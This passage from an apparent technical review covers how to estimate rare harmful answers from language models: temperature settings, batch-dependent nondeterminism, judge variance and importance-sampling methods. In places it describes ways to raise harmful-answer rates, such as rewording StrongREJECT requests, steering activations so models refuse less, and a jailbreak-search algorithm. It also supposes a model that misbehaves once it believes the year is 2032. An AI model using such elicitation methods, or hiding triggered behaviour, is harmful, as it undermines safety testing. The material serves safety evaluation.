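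The difference in scoring isn't enough to explain the gap. Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to the labels from the 100-answer test gives 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B, well below the scores from three answers. Taking more answers makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, and with 90 prompts, chance would typically move the three-answer score by less than 0.02. Something else must have differed between the two tests, such as how the judge applied its labels. The failure rates are still useful, but their contrast with the benchmark scores is weak evidence that more answers revealed hidden risk.

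The benchmark scores also differed more than they appear to. Gemma lost 2.2 points out of 100, twice the 1.1 that GPT-OSS-20B lost, and their failure rates differed by a similar factor of 2.5.

### Capability tests

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy and sampled answers on seven capability benchmarks, with up to 128 samples per question at temperature 1. Greedy decoding usually scored higher. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% of the programming tasks in HumanEval with greedy decoding but only 31.8% on average with sampling. The main exception was AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, where the same model scored 26.8 with greedy decoding and 29.2 with sampling. The choice of method could also change which model ranked higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B scored slightly higher than Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding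 (23.7 to 23.5) but lower with sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

This is partly because one wrong token can ruin a long calculation. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) defines the sampling risk at a position as the accuracy of continuing greedily minus the expected accuracy if the model samples the next token and then continues greedily. In one example, greedy decoding writes 20 as the price of a pair of sports shoes and reaches the correct total, but if the model samples 30 instead, the total is wrong. Tasks with more steps give the model more chances to make such a mistake. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Phi-4's accuracy on the most deeply nested expressions fell from 34.6% to 12.7% when the temperature was raised from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on shallow ones stayed between 53% and 63%.

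Newer results are more mixed. *3DCodeBench* found no clear difference between temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, although results were worse at temperature 2. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on mathematics with greedy decoding and 60.0% at temperature 0.6, but a reasoning model scored slightly higher on logic problems with sampling (97.2%) than with greedy decoding (95.0%).

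*Scrouting* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for sampling. The model it tests searches a software project for the files needed for a programming task. Its score for finding the right files was 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with one sample at temperature 0.9. The greedy score was lower because the model gave a result in only 21% of cases, compared with 72% when sampling. The greedy results were somewhat better when there were any, so a greedy test alone would have understated the model's ability to find the files.

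These findings also matter for tests of dangerous capabilities. If a harmful task requires many correct steps, greedy decoding could understate how often a model agrees to help but overstate how useful its help would be. A safety test that scores only refusals would miss the overstated usefulness.

### Which temperature to test

A temperature sweep can show whether a model's harm rate depends on temperature, and at what point its text becomes incoherent. Testers can't assume the results apply to another model, since a higher temperature increased harm in the Llama models that Fraser and colleagues tested, had no clear effect on their Mistral models, and reduced failures in GPT-OSS-20B. They also can't safely infer the harm rate between two tested temperatures. In the example with 1,000 nonsensical answers, tests at temperatures 0 and 2 would find harm rates of 0% and 3.6% and miss the 30%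 rate at temperature 1.

Testing at the temperature and truncation settings that users get is the surest way to learn the harm rate they face. The temperature varies between products. La Rosa lists defaults of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for the software llama.cpp and 1 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, while Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models.

Testing several temperatures also leaves fewer answers for each. Larsen's five seeds per temperature are enough to compare averages over 876 requests, but they provide little information about any single request. If all five answers are harmless, the 95% upper bound on q at that temperature is still 45%. Drawing all 20 answers at the deployed temperature would lower the bound to 14% if they were all harmless. When users can choose the temperature, a tester can run a small sweep to look for the riskiest permitted setting and then draw most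 of the answers there.

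## Measurements of repeated runs at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but hardware effects caused some of the temperature-zero flips in Larsen's tests. These effects come from tiny rounding errors, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in random orders and got 102 different results.

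A language model computes each token's score from a huge number of such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and how its software splits up the sums depends partly on the batch's size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, although no text from the other requests gets into the answer.

Repeated runs at temperature zero can give different results because a user's request is processed in a batch with other users' requests, and the user can't predict which ones. A common explanation is instead that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the software normally combines the cores' results in a fixed order, so an identical batch gives identical results.

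Experiments by Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, fit this explanation. When they ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B on one prompt at a time, none of 60 answers changed between repeated runs. Processing four prompts together changed 69% of 150 answers within the first 128 tokens. Speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them at once, changed 60%. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the number and type of GPUs can also change temperature-zero answers.

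Runs that seem identical can differ for reasons other than rounding. *Dating the Model* (2026) traced some differences to the current date, which appeared in the model's hidden instructions, and the answers stopped changing once the researchers fixed the date. Some services also accept a temperature setting but ignore it, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports of DeepSeek's reasoning model, so a run labelled "temperature zero" may be a random sample.

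### From a near tie to a different answer

Rounding changes a greedy answer only if it puts another token's score above the leading token's. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that this requires rounding to change the gap between the two scores by more than the gap's original size.

In the fake-ID request, one reply began "I can't provide" and the other "I can provide". Suppose that after "I can", only two tokens have any noticeable probability: "'t", with a score of 14.0625, and "provide", with a score of 14. These are neighbouring values in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which scores between 8 and 16 are multiples of 0.0625. In a larger batch, rounding could move each score by one step in opposite directions. Suppose also that every answer continuing with "provide" is harmful and every other answer is harmless.

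| | Prompt run alone | Prompt run in a larger batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of "'t" | 14.0625 | 14 |
| Score of "provide" | 14 | 14.0625 |
| Greedy answer | Refusal | List of steps |
| Judge's label | Harmless | Harmful |
| q at temperature 1 | 48.4% | 51.6% |

After the flip, the model computes every later token from text that begins "I can provide", so the rest of the answer has little in common with the original. The label changes from harmless to harmful, but the query risk q, the probability that one sampled answer is harmful, rises by only about three percentage points.

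Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, checked how close the two leading tokens' scores have to be for batching to change the top token. They had the model Qwen2.5-0.5B make 32,640 next-token predictions with each text run alone, then again in batches of 32. The top token changed 62 times, always where the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of the predictions had a gap that small. This test used float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16. When they compared formats, they counted 320 changes in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in the much finer 32-bit format.

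About 1% of the bfloat16 predictions changed, but a long answer is more likely to contain a change than a single prediction is to change. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, 72% of 128-token answers would contain at least one change, close to the 69% that Khan and Kumar R observed with batches of four.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They gave four models exam questions in batches with other questions, repeated each test 50 times on four types of GPU, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1.

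Fu and colleagues found that the scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference must come from softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, a small change in its score changes p by about p(1 - p) times as much. Increasing the score by 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but raises 99% only to 99.1% and 0.1% only to 0.11%. Rounding therefore also has little effect on q when harmful answers are rare.

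A tester may be able to use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how sensitive the answer is to rounding. This should work for finding near ties between tokens along the greedy answer. But it can't show whether the answer would be harmful if rounding flipped one of those ties, because the model never writes that answer during the run.

### How often answers change

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference would not matter to most readers.

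Testers usually care more about changes in the result than in the wording. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* by running eight multiple-choice tasks ten times on five older models. On a task about humorous changes to film and band names, GPT-4o never answered a question with the same text in all ten runs, but it chose the same option every time for 95.2% of the questions. Longer answers were less stable.

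Accuracy still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs on some tasks. Atil and colleagues also report a gap of about 70 points between the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in ten runs and the share it answered correctly every time. Both shares combine results from all ten runs, so the gap is not a difference between actual runs. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, the shares were 75% and 3%.

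Rounding may not explain all of this variation. The researchers used hosted services they didn't control, and could only guess at what changed between runs. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were identical across runs.

A more controlled test on a 2026 serving system found much smaller effects on accuracy. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using the serving software SGLang with its standard settings.

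| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7% to 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.6% to 94.9% |

Accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, less than it could have given how many answers changed, because newly correct and newly wrong answers partly cancelled out. The models also solved nearly all of these problems, which left less room for variation than the harder tasks that Atil and colleagues used.

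Refusals seem to be fairly stable too. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three small models at different batch sizes. With automatic scoring, 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts changed, compared with 0.14% on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent flips, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring errors, such as labelling a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected flip rate was about 0.16%, although it depends on one person's reading.

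In a larger test of 15 models, the automatic flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Of the flips with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test that mixed different kinds of requests in a batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards the less safe answer. The evidence doesn't show that batching makes models more or less safe in general.

Speculative decoding also had little effect on average safety. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), changing the number of guessed tokens from 1 to 12 moved Llama-3.1-70B's results by at most 0.36 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about any one prompt, because the outcomes of individual requests can change in opposite directions and leave the average the same.

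### Separating the model from the judge

Nearly three quarters of the flips that Kadadekar checked came from the scorer, so a flip rate based on labels alone is weak evidence about the model. A tester can separate the scorer's flips from the model's by saving every answer and scoring each one several times. If the label changes while the text stays the same, the change came from the scorer. The tester can then find the model's share by comparing the average verdicts on different answers.

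Without this check, a judge's randomness can look like a property of the model being tested. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) audited aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program uses a language model to grade answers as pass or fail, but it did not set that model's temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. Grades for borderline items flipped between identical runs, with up to about 50% disagreement on a single item over 20 runs.

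Tamba made 690 calls to graders from two providers, using five combinations of sampling settings. Setting the temperature to zero reduced flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped when top-k was 1, which forces greedy decoding by leaving only the most probable token. (Some newer Claude models no longer accept a temperature setting.) The result shows that flips persist, but because the seven items were borderline, it can't be used as a flip rate for a whole benchmark.

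The remaining flips probably occur when two choices have nearly equal scores. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety judges, when rerun at temperature zero, sometimes changed their vote on which of two answers was safer. It attributes this to small rounding differences combined with similar scores for the two choices, and recommends repeating such judgements and averaging them.

Grading at temperature zero is more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a model score 30 fixed answers for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the average scores had a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended ranking of the answers at all three temperatures.

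A greedy verdict also hides the judge's uncertainty, just as a greedy answer hides the model's other answers. Suppose a judge gives the verdict "harmful" a probability of 60%. At temperature 1, two verdicts on the same answer would differ 48% of the time. At temperature zero, the verdict is nearly always "harmful", and the tester can't tell that its probability was only 60%. If the verdict is a single token, the tester can avoid this by reading the token's probability.

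### Why repeated greedy runs are not samples

Rounding makes greedy answers vary, but it mainly reveals alternatives that were nearly tied with the greedy choice, so 1,000 runs of a prompt at temperature zero can't be treated as 1,000 random samples. Across three ways of running the model, Khan and Kumar R found 296 answers that departed from the original. Where each answer first departed, the two leading scores were at most 0.375 apart. If a harmful opening has a probability of 5% and a refusal has 95%, the gap is 2.94, nearly eight times as large. The harmful opening would appear about 50 times in 1,000 sampled answers, but almost certainly never in 1,000 greedy runs.

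When an alternative appears in repeated greedy runs, its frequency doesn't measure the probability the model assigns to it. A gap of 0.375 means that the second token is 69% as probable as the first. If the gap in the Feynman answers was no larger than that, sampling at temperature 1 would produce the "New York City" wording in at least 41% of the cases where it produced one of the two wordings. That wording appeared in 0.8% of the greedy runs, which probably reflects how often the server added the numbers in a particular order.

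Repeated greedy runs aren't independent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly the same pattern of disturbances with batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same way each time. For texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any size they tried. A tester who repeats a prompt 100 times may therefore have made only one or two different calculations.

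Answers also vary much less at temperature zero than with sampling. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and counted distinct answers. At temperature zero, the count was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, it was nearly 99% for both.

A real flip between a harmless and a harmful greedy answer is still a useful warning. If the two answers diverge in the first few tokens, as in the fake-ID example, q could be large, and the tester should sample that prompt many times. A flip after several hundred tokens is harder to interpret, because the two choices are close in probability only after that exact text, which sampling may rarely produce.

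### Uses of exact reproducibility

Servers can give identical answers if their software always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With the order fixed, all of Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers to its Feynman prompt were the same. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which labels had seemed to flip. With the standard software, 22 flipped, and with the fixed order, none did.

Preventing server load from changing a model's answers is useful for regression tests, in which developers check whether a software update has changed the model's behaviour. On the standard server that Xin and colleagues tested, load alone changed the text of 37% to 60% of answers, so comparing texts before and after an update would show hundreds of differences that the update didn't cause. If load can't change the answers, any difference must come from the update. This also helps with debugging, where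 a developer changes one thing at a time to find the cause of a fault. Joshi and colleagues oppose making deterministic answers the default, but they consider exact reproducibility valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

Developers can also replay a known failure to see whether a fix has removed it. But a fix that corrects the greedy answer may barely change the risk, because the label can flip when q moves by only a few percentage points, as in the fake-ID example.

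Answers sampled above temperature zero can be reproduced exactly. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 with recorded seeds, then reproduced every one exactly in different batches. A tester with such a system can therefore sample at the deployed settings and still replay any harmful answer.

The main drawback is lower speed. Thinking Machines Lab's server took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with a fixed order of addition, compared with 26 seconds normally. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring a fixed order could cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own method, which keeps most of the fast calculations and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It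 guarantees identical answers only for the same model, hardware setup and software settings, so a tester who finds a harmful answer should save its text as well as its seed.

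## Tests that vary the prompt while decoding stays deterministic

If a product runs at temperature zero on a server that gives reproducible answers, each prompt's query risk q is either 0 or 1, and a greedy test shows exactly what users will get. This is the best argument for greedy testing, and developers can build such products. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that standard model APIs commonly offer greedy decoding, although that doesn't show how many products use it.

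A greedy run tests only one exact prompt, which includes all the text the model receives, such as hidden instructions, the date and earlier messages. Users word the same request in many ways, and a different wording can get a different greedy answer. In a product that uses greedy decoding, tail risk therefore comes from variation in the prompts. The relevant quantity is the greedy failure rate g, the probability that a prompt drawn at random from users' requests gets a harmful greedy answer.

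### One wording and a million requests

Suppose 1 in 10,000 wordings of a request gets a harmful greedy answer. A tester who picks one wording at random will see a harmless answer 99.99% of the time, and repeating the run with that wording will give the same answer. If a million users each independently pick a wording at random, they will get about 100 harmful answers.

If all million users copied the same randomly chosen wording from a web page, the average would still be 100, but there would be a 99.99% chance of no harmful answers and a 0.01% chance of a million. With greedy decoding, a prompt that fails once will fail every time, so anyone who finds one can reuse or share it.

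The tester has to vary the wording to find such failures. A set of 10,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of including a failing one, and a set of about 30,000 has a 95% chance. The 3/n rule for harmless sampled answers also applies here, with n counting prompts instead of answers. If a benchmark of 313 requests produces no harmful greedy answers, the 95% upper bound on g is 0.95%, so a million similar requests could produce about 9,500 harmful answers.

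Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center pointed out in his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) that the randomness in a model's answers can be treated as part of its input. A sampled answer depends on the prompt and a series of random numbers. If both count as input, the model is deterministic, and q is the probability that the random numbers lead to a harmful answer.

The same statistics therefore apply to prompts and answers, but prompts are harder to test because a tester can only guess which ones users will send. For answers, the tester can always draw more random numbers from the right distribution. The 3/n rule assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of users' requests, and the prompts in a benchmark written by researchers usually aren't.

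### A target token in place of a harmful answer

The main formal treatment of this problem comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate

Pr[M(x) = t],

where x is a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, M(x) is the model's greedy next token, and t is a target token. The target stands in for a harmful answer. In the talk, Hilton gives the example of "tree". Checking for one token requires no judge, so the results contain no false alarms.

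The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of prompts. In one distribution, each prompt was "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. In another, each prompt was English words in random order. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts.

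Each estimation method had only enough computing power for about 65,000 prompts. If the target's probability is 1 in 10 million, that many random prompts have only a 0.65% chance of producing it at least once. Wu and Hilton therefore compared two families of methods designed to do better than random testing.

### Searching for prompts that produce the target

Importance sampling draws prompts from a new distribution in which the target comes up more often. To correct for the change, it weights each prompt x that produces the target by p(x)/s(x), where p(x) and s(x) are the prompt's probabilities under the original and new distributions.

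Suppose the model outputs "tree" only if two particular tokens appear at two particular positions, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability of "tree" is then 1 in a million, and 65,000 random prompts will probably not produce it. If the new distribution raises each token's probability to 1 in 10, about 650 of the 65,000 prompts will produce "tree". Each of these prompts gets a weight of (0.001/0.1)², or 1 in 10,000. The estimate is 1% times 1 in 10,000, which is the correct 1 in a million.

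It is hard to find a good new distribution without knowing which tokens matter. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the target's score. It estimates how much each possible token at each position would raise that score on average, then gives higher probability to the tokens with the largest estimates. Because it treats every position separately, it can miss cases where the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

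Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole prompts instead. It starts with a random prompt, picks a position, and uses gradients to propose a replacement token. It accepts or rejects the change by a rule that leads it to sample high-scoring prompts more often. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts.

### Extrapolating from the model's activations

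Any search can fail if the prompts that trigger the behaviour are too hard to find. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not be enough to trigger the behaviour, because the model could detect other inconsistencies. A clearer case is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting one is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

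The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need a successful prompt. Its main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), runs n random prompts and records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its final scores. QLD then splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. One part lies along a direction that favours the target, and the other contains everything else.

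QLD then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real sets of activations into n² artificial ones. With 65,536 prompts, that makes about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The estimate is the share of combinations for which the target would get the highest score.

This calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If real prompts never produce extreme values of both parts together, QLD still combines those values and can give a positive probability to an outcome that never happens.

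### Results and limits

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the study, reports that both importance-sampling methods beat QLD. QLD beat a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. That simpler method did barely better than guessing the same probability every time. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

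However, the comparison gave the search methods some help. When a search finds no successful prompt, its estimated probability is zero, which incurs an infinite penalty under the scoring rule Wu and Hilton used. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula, ax^c + b, which can turn a zero into a small positive number. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which a tester of a real product wouldn't have.

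The experiments are also far from a realistic safety test. Their prompts are strings of independently chosen tokens, and the output they test for is a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton's general definition allows any yes-or-no property of a model's output, including how another model classifies a long answer, but the experiments don't test the methods on such properties.

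### Later work on the same problem

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without adjusting the estimates. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 1 in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of 1 in 10. It starts with many sets of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target. It then copies those sets, changes the copies slightly, and repeats the process until the target has the highest score. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage.

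These estimates were less biased than QLD's, but their errors varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. Under the scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. QLD did better than the new method under that rule because it usually overestimated. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as well as QLD on the two-layer model.

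A tester deciding whether to release a product might reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high. But the new method and QLD both use artificial activations that may not correspond to any real prompt, so neither gives a guaranteed upper limit on risk. Parulekar and Liu also used the same three small models and random-token prompts, and they say performance at modern scale is untested.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated approximately how a whole distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a network, instead of running individual inputs through it. For the same amount of computation, this sometimes beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. But the networks were simple and untrained, with random weights, so the result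 is far from a test of a chatbot.

### Twenty-five ways to make the same request

Angell and colleagues tested realistic rewordings on much larger models. They asked Grok-3 to reword StrongREJECT requests without trying to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four of the 313, which left 309 requests with 25 new wordings each, or 7,725 in all. They then used importance sampling over answers to estimate q for each wording.

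Estimates for different wordings of the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated q was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording, which mainly replaced words with near-synonyms. The lower figure is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but even if the true value were 1 in 10,000, the rewording would still be 1,900 times as risky.

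The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance. To check for this, the researchers repeated their 100-sample test with each request's highest-scoring rewording.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, riskiest rewording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The large differences in ordinary samples show that chance errors in the estimates can't explain the whole effect. The table compares one original with the worst of 25 alternatives, so it doesn't show that rewording makes a request riskier on average. If all 26 wordings came from the same distribution, the original would be the riskiest only about 4% of the time.

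Some rewordings also changed the request slightly. One original asked for help with a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording left out the trick. Another asked how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, and its rewording asked how to "physically confront" the neighbour and avoid detection. A model might reasonably be more willing to answer the milder version, so some of the variation may come from the change in meaning, not just the wording.

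These figures are probabilities for sampled answers, so they show that risk depends on wording but don't measure failures under greedy decoding. If q rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the greedy answer will probably stay harmless. Angell and colleagues note that greedy decoding would miss many of the shifts.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a measure that comes closer to greedy failures. Its "behavior frequency" is the share of prompts whose q is above a chosen threshold. If a model can give only two answers, each a single token, the greedy answer is harmful whenever q is above one half, so the greedy failure rate equals the behavior frequency at that threshold. For longer answers, no threshold reliably gives the greedy failure rate, because the greedy answer can be harmless at a q of 64%, as in the example with 20 decisions, or harmful at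 a q of 10%.

A tester could measure greedy failures directly by generating one greedy answer to each of the 7,725 rewordings. That would take about 1/400 as many answers per model as drawing 10,000 samples for each of the 313 original requests. If all the answers were harmless and the rewordings counted as independent draws, the 95% upper bound on g would be 0.04%. But wordings of the same request probably tend to succeed or fail together. If all 25 wordings of each request always did so, the test would have only 309 independent observations, and the bound would rise to 0.96%.

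## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of samples

If a product samples its answers, a tester has to estimate each prompt's query risk q. When failures are rare, plain sampling requires many answers to do this well. Suppose q is 0.001 and the tester draws 500 answers. There is a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none are harmful, and the tester will then estimate q as zero. There is a 30% chance that exactly one is harmful, which gives an estimate of 0.002, twice the true value. The estimate can't be exactly 0.001, because 500 answers can only give multiples of 0.002.

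The tester needs about 100/q answers to a request to get the standard error of a plain estimate of q down to a tenth of q. That is 100,000 answers if q is 0.001 and a million if q is 0.0001. At the lower value, testing the 313 StrongREJECT requests would take 313 million answers per model.

### Weighting answers from a less safe model

Importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton applied to random prompts, also works for random answers to a single prompt. The tester draws answers from a proposal model, usually an altered version of the tested model that fails more often. The tester then weights each harmful answer by its path probability under the tested model divided by its path probability under the proposal. The estimate of q is the total weight divided by the number of answers drawn.

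Suppose the tested model fails 0.1% of the time and the proposal model fails 20% of the time, with every harmful answer 200 times as probable under the proposal as under the tested model. Each failure drawn from the proposal then has a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. In 500 draws the tester sees about 100 failures with a total weight of 0.5, and dividing by 500 gives the correct failure rate of 0.001. The tester can compute the weights from the two models' token probabilities without knowing the failure rate in advance. The standard error is about 9% of the failure rate, and matching it by sampling from the tested model directly would take 125,000 draws.

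The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can, but it can be unreliable if the weights are uneven. Suppose the tested model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.0005, so the true value is 0.001. The proposal gives the first kind 19.99% of the time and the second only 0.01% of the time, so their weights are about 0.0025 and 5. In about 95% of tests with 500 draws, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about 0.0005, half the true value. In the other 5%, it appears, usually once, which raises the estimate to about 0.0105, roughly ten times the true value.

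Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the proposal's failure rate, then

(standard error / q)² = (1/n) × [(1 - r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large when the proposal rarely fails. D (the chi-square divergence) measures how much the proposal's mixture of harmful answers differs from the tested model's, and is zero when all harmful answers have the same weight. The table applies the formula to the examples.

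| Method, with 500 draws and q = 0.001 | Expected failures | Standard error as a share of q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 0.5 | 141% |
| Proposal with equal weights | 100 | 9% |
| Proposal with uneven weights | 100 | 224% |

The uneven proposal is worse than plain sampling, even though it produces 200 times as many failures. The tester would usually have no warning, because in most tests all of the roughly 100 failures have the same small weight. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights in a sample can't show whether the proposal undersamples harmful answers missing from that sample.

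### Choosing the proposal model

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by changing the tested model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. A stronger change produces more harmful answers but also makes the proposal less like the tested model, so the weights become more uneven. They use two other adjustments to limit this unevenness.

One way to limit the weights is to mix the two models' next-token probabilities. If the tested model supplies half of the mixture, every token keeps at least half of its original probability, so no token can have a weight above 2. That limit is useful for a few tokens, but over 300 tokens it would allow weights as high as 2^300. The other way is to use the proposal model only for the beginning of the answer and then switch to the tested model. Every token after the switch has a weight of 1, so with an even mixture and a switch after ten tokens,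 the weight of the whole answer can't exceed 2^10, or 1,024.

A perfect proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model does. Every answer would then have a weight of q, and a single draw would give the right estimate. Building this proposal directly would require already knowing which answers are harmful and how probable they are, so Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to look for the closest match among the proposals they can build. They draw answers from proposals with randomly chosen settings and reweight the harmful ones to match the tested model's probabilities. They then choose the settings that make those weighted harmful answers most probable.

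They chose each model's proposal using 10% of the StrongREJECT requests, then used it for every request to that model. This saves work, but a proposal that suits most requests may miss the way the model fails on others. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Without truncation, the true q can't be zero if even one possible answer would count as harmful.

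### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling. With 500 samples, their method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 plain samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. The reduction in samples was also larger for rarer failures when they tested two models for sycophancy and for hallucination (making up facts), though each test used only 20 questions.

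For StrongREJECT, the researchers compared estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, the same samples that had included harmful answers to requests whose greedy answers were safe. These samples measure low probabilities only roughly. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also left out requests with no harmful answers in the 10,000, which excluded about 26% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 82% of those to Olmo-3-7B.

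Leaving them out makes sense for a comparison of ratios, but it means the test covers only the less rare failures. It can also make a good estimate look wrong. A request with a q of 1 in 100,000 enters the comparison only if it happens to produce a harmful answer, and plain sampling then puts its q at 1 in 10,000 or more. An accurate importance-sampling estimate would appear at least ten times too low. No comparison is possible for much smaller figures, such as the 5 in a trillion estimated for Phi-4 on one request.

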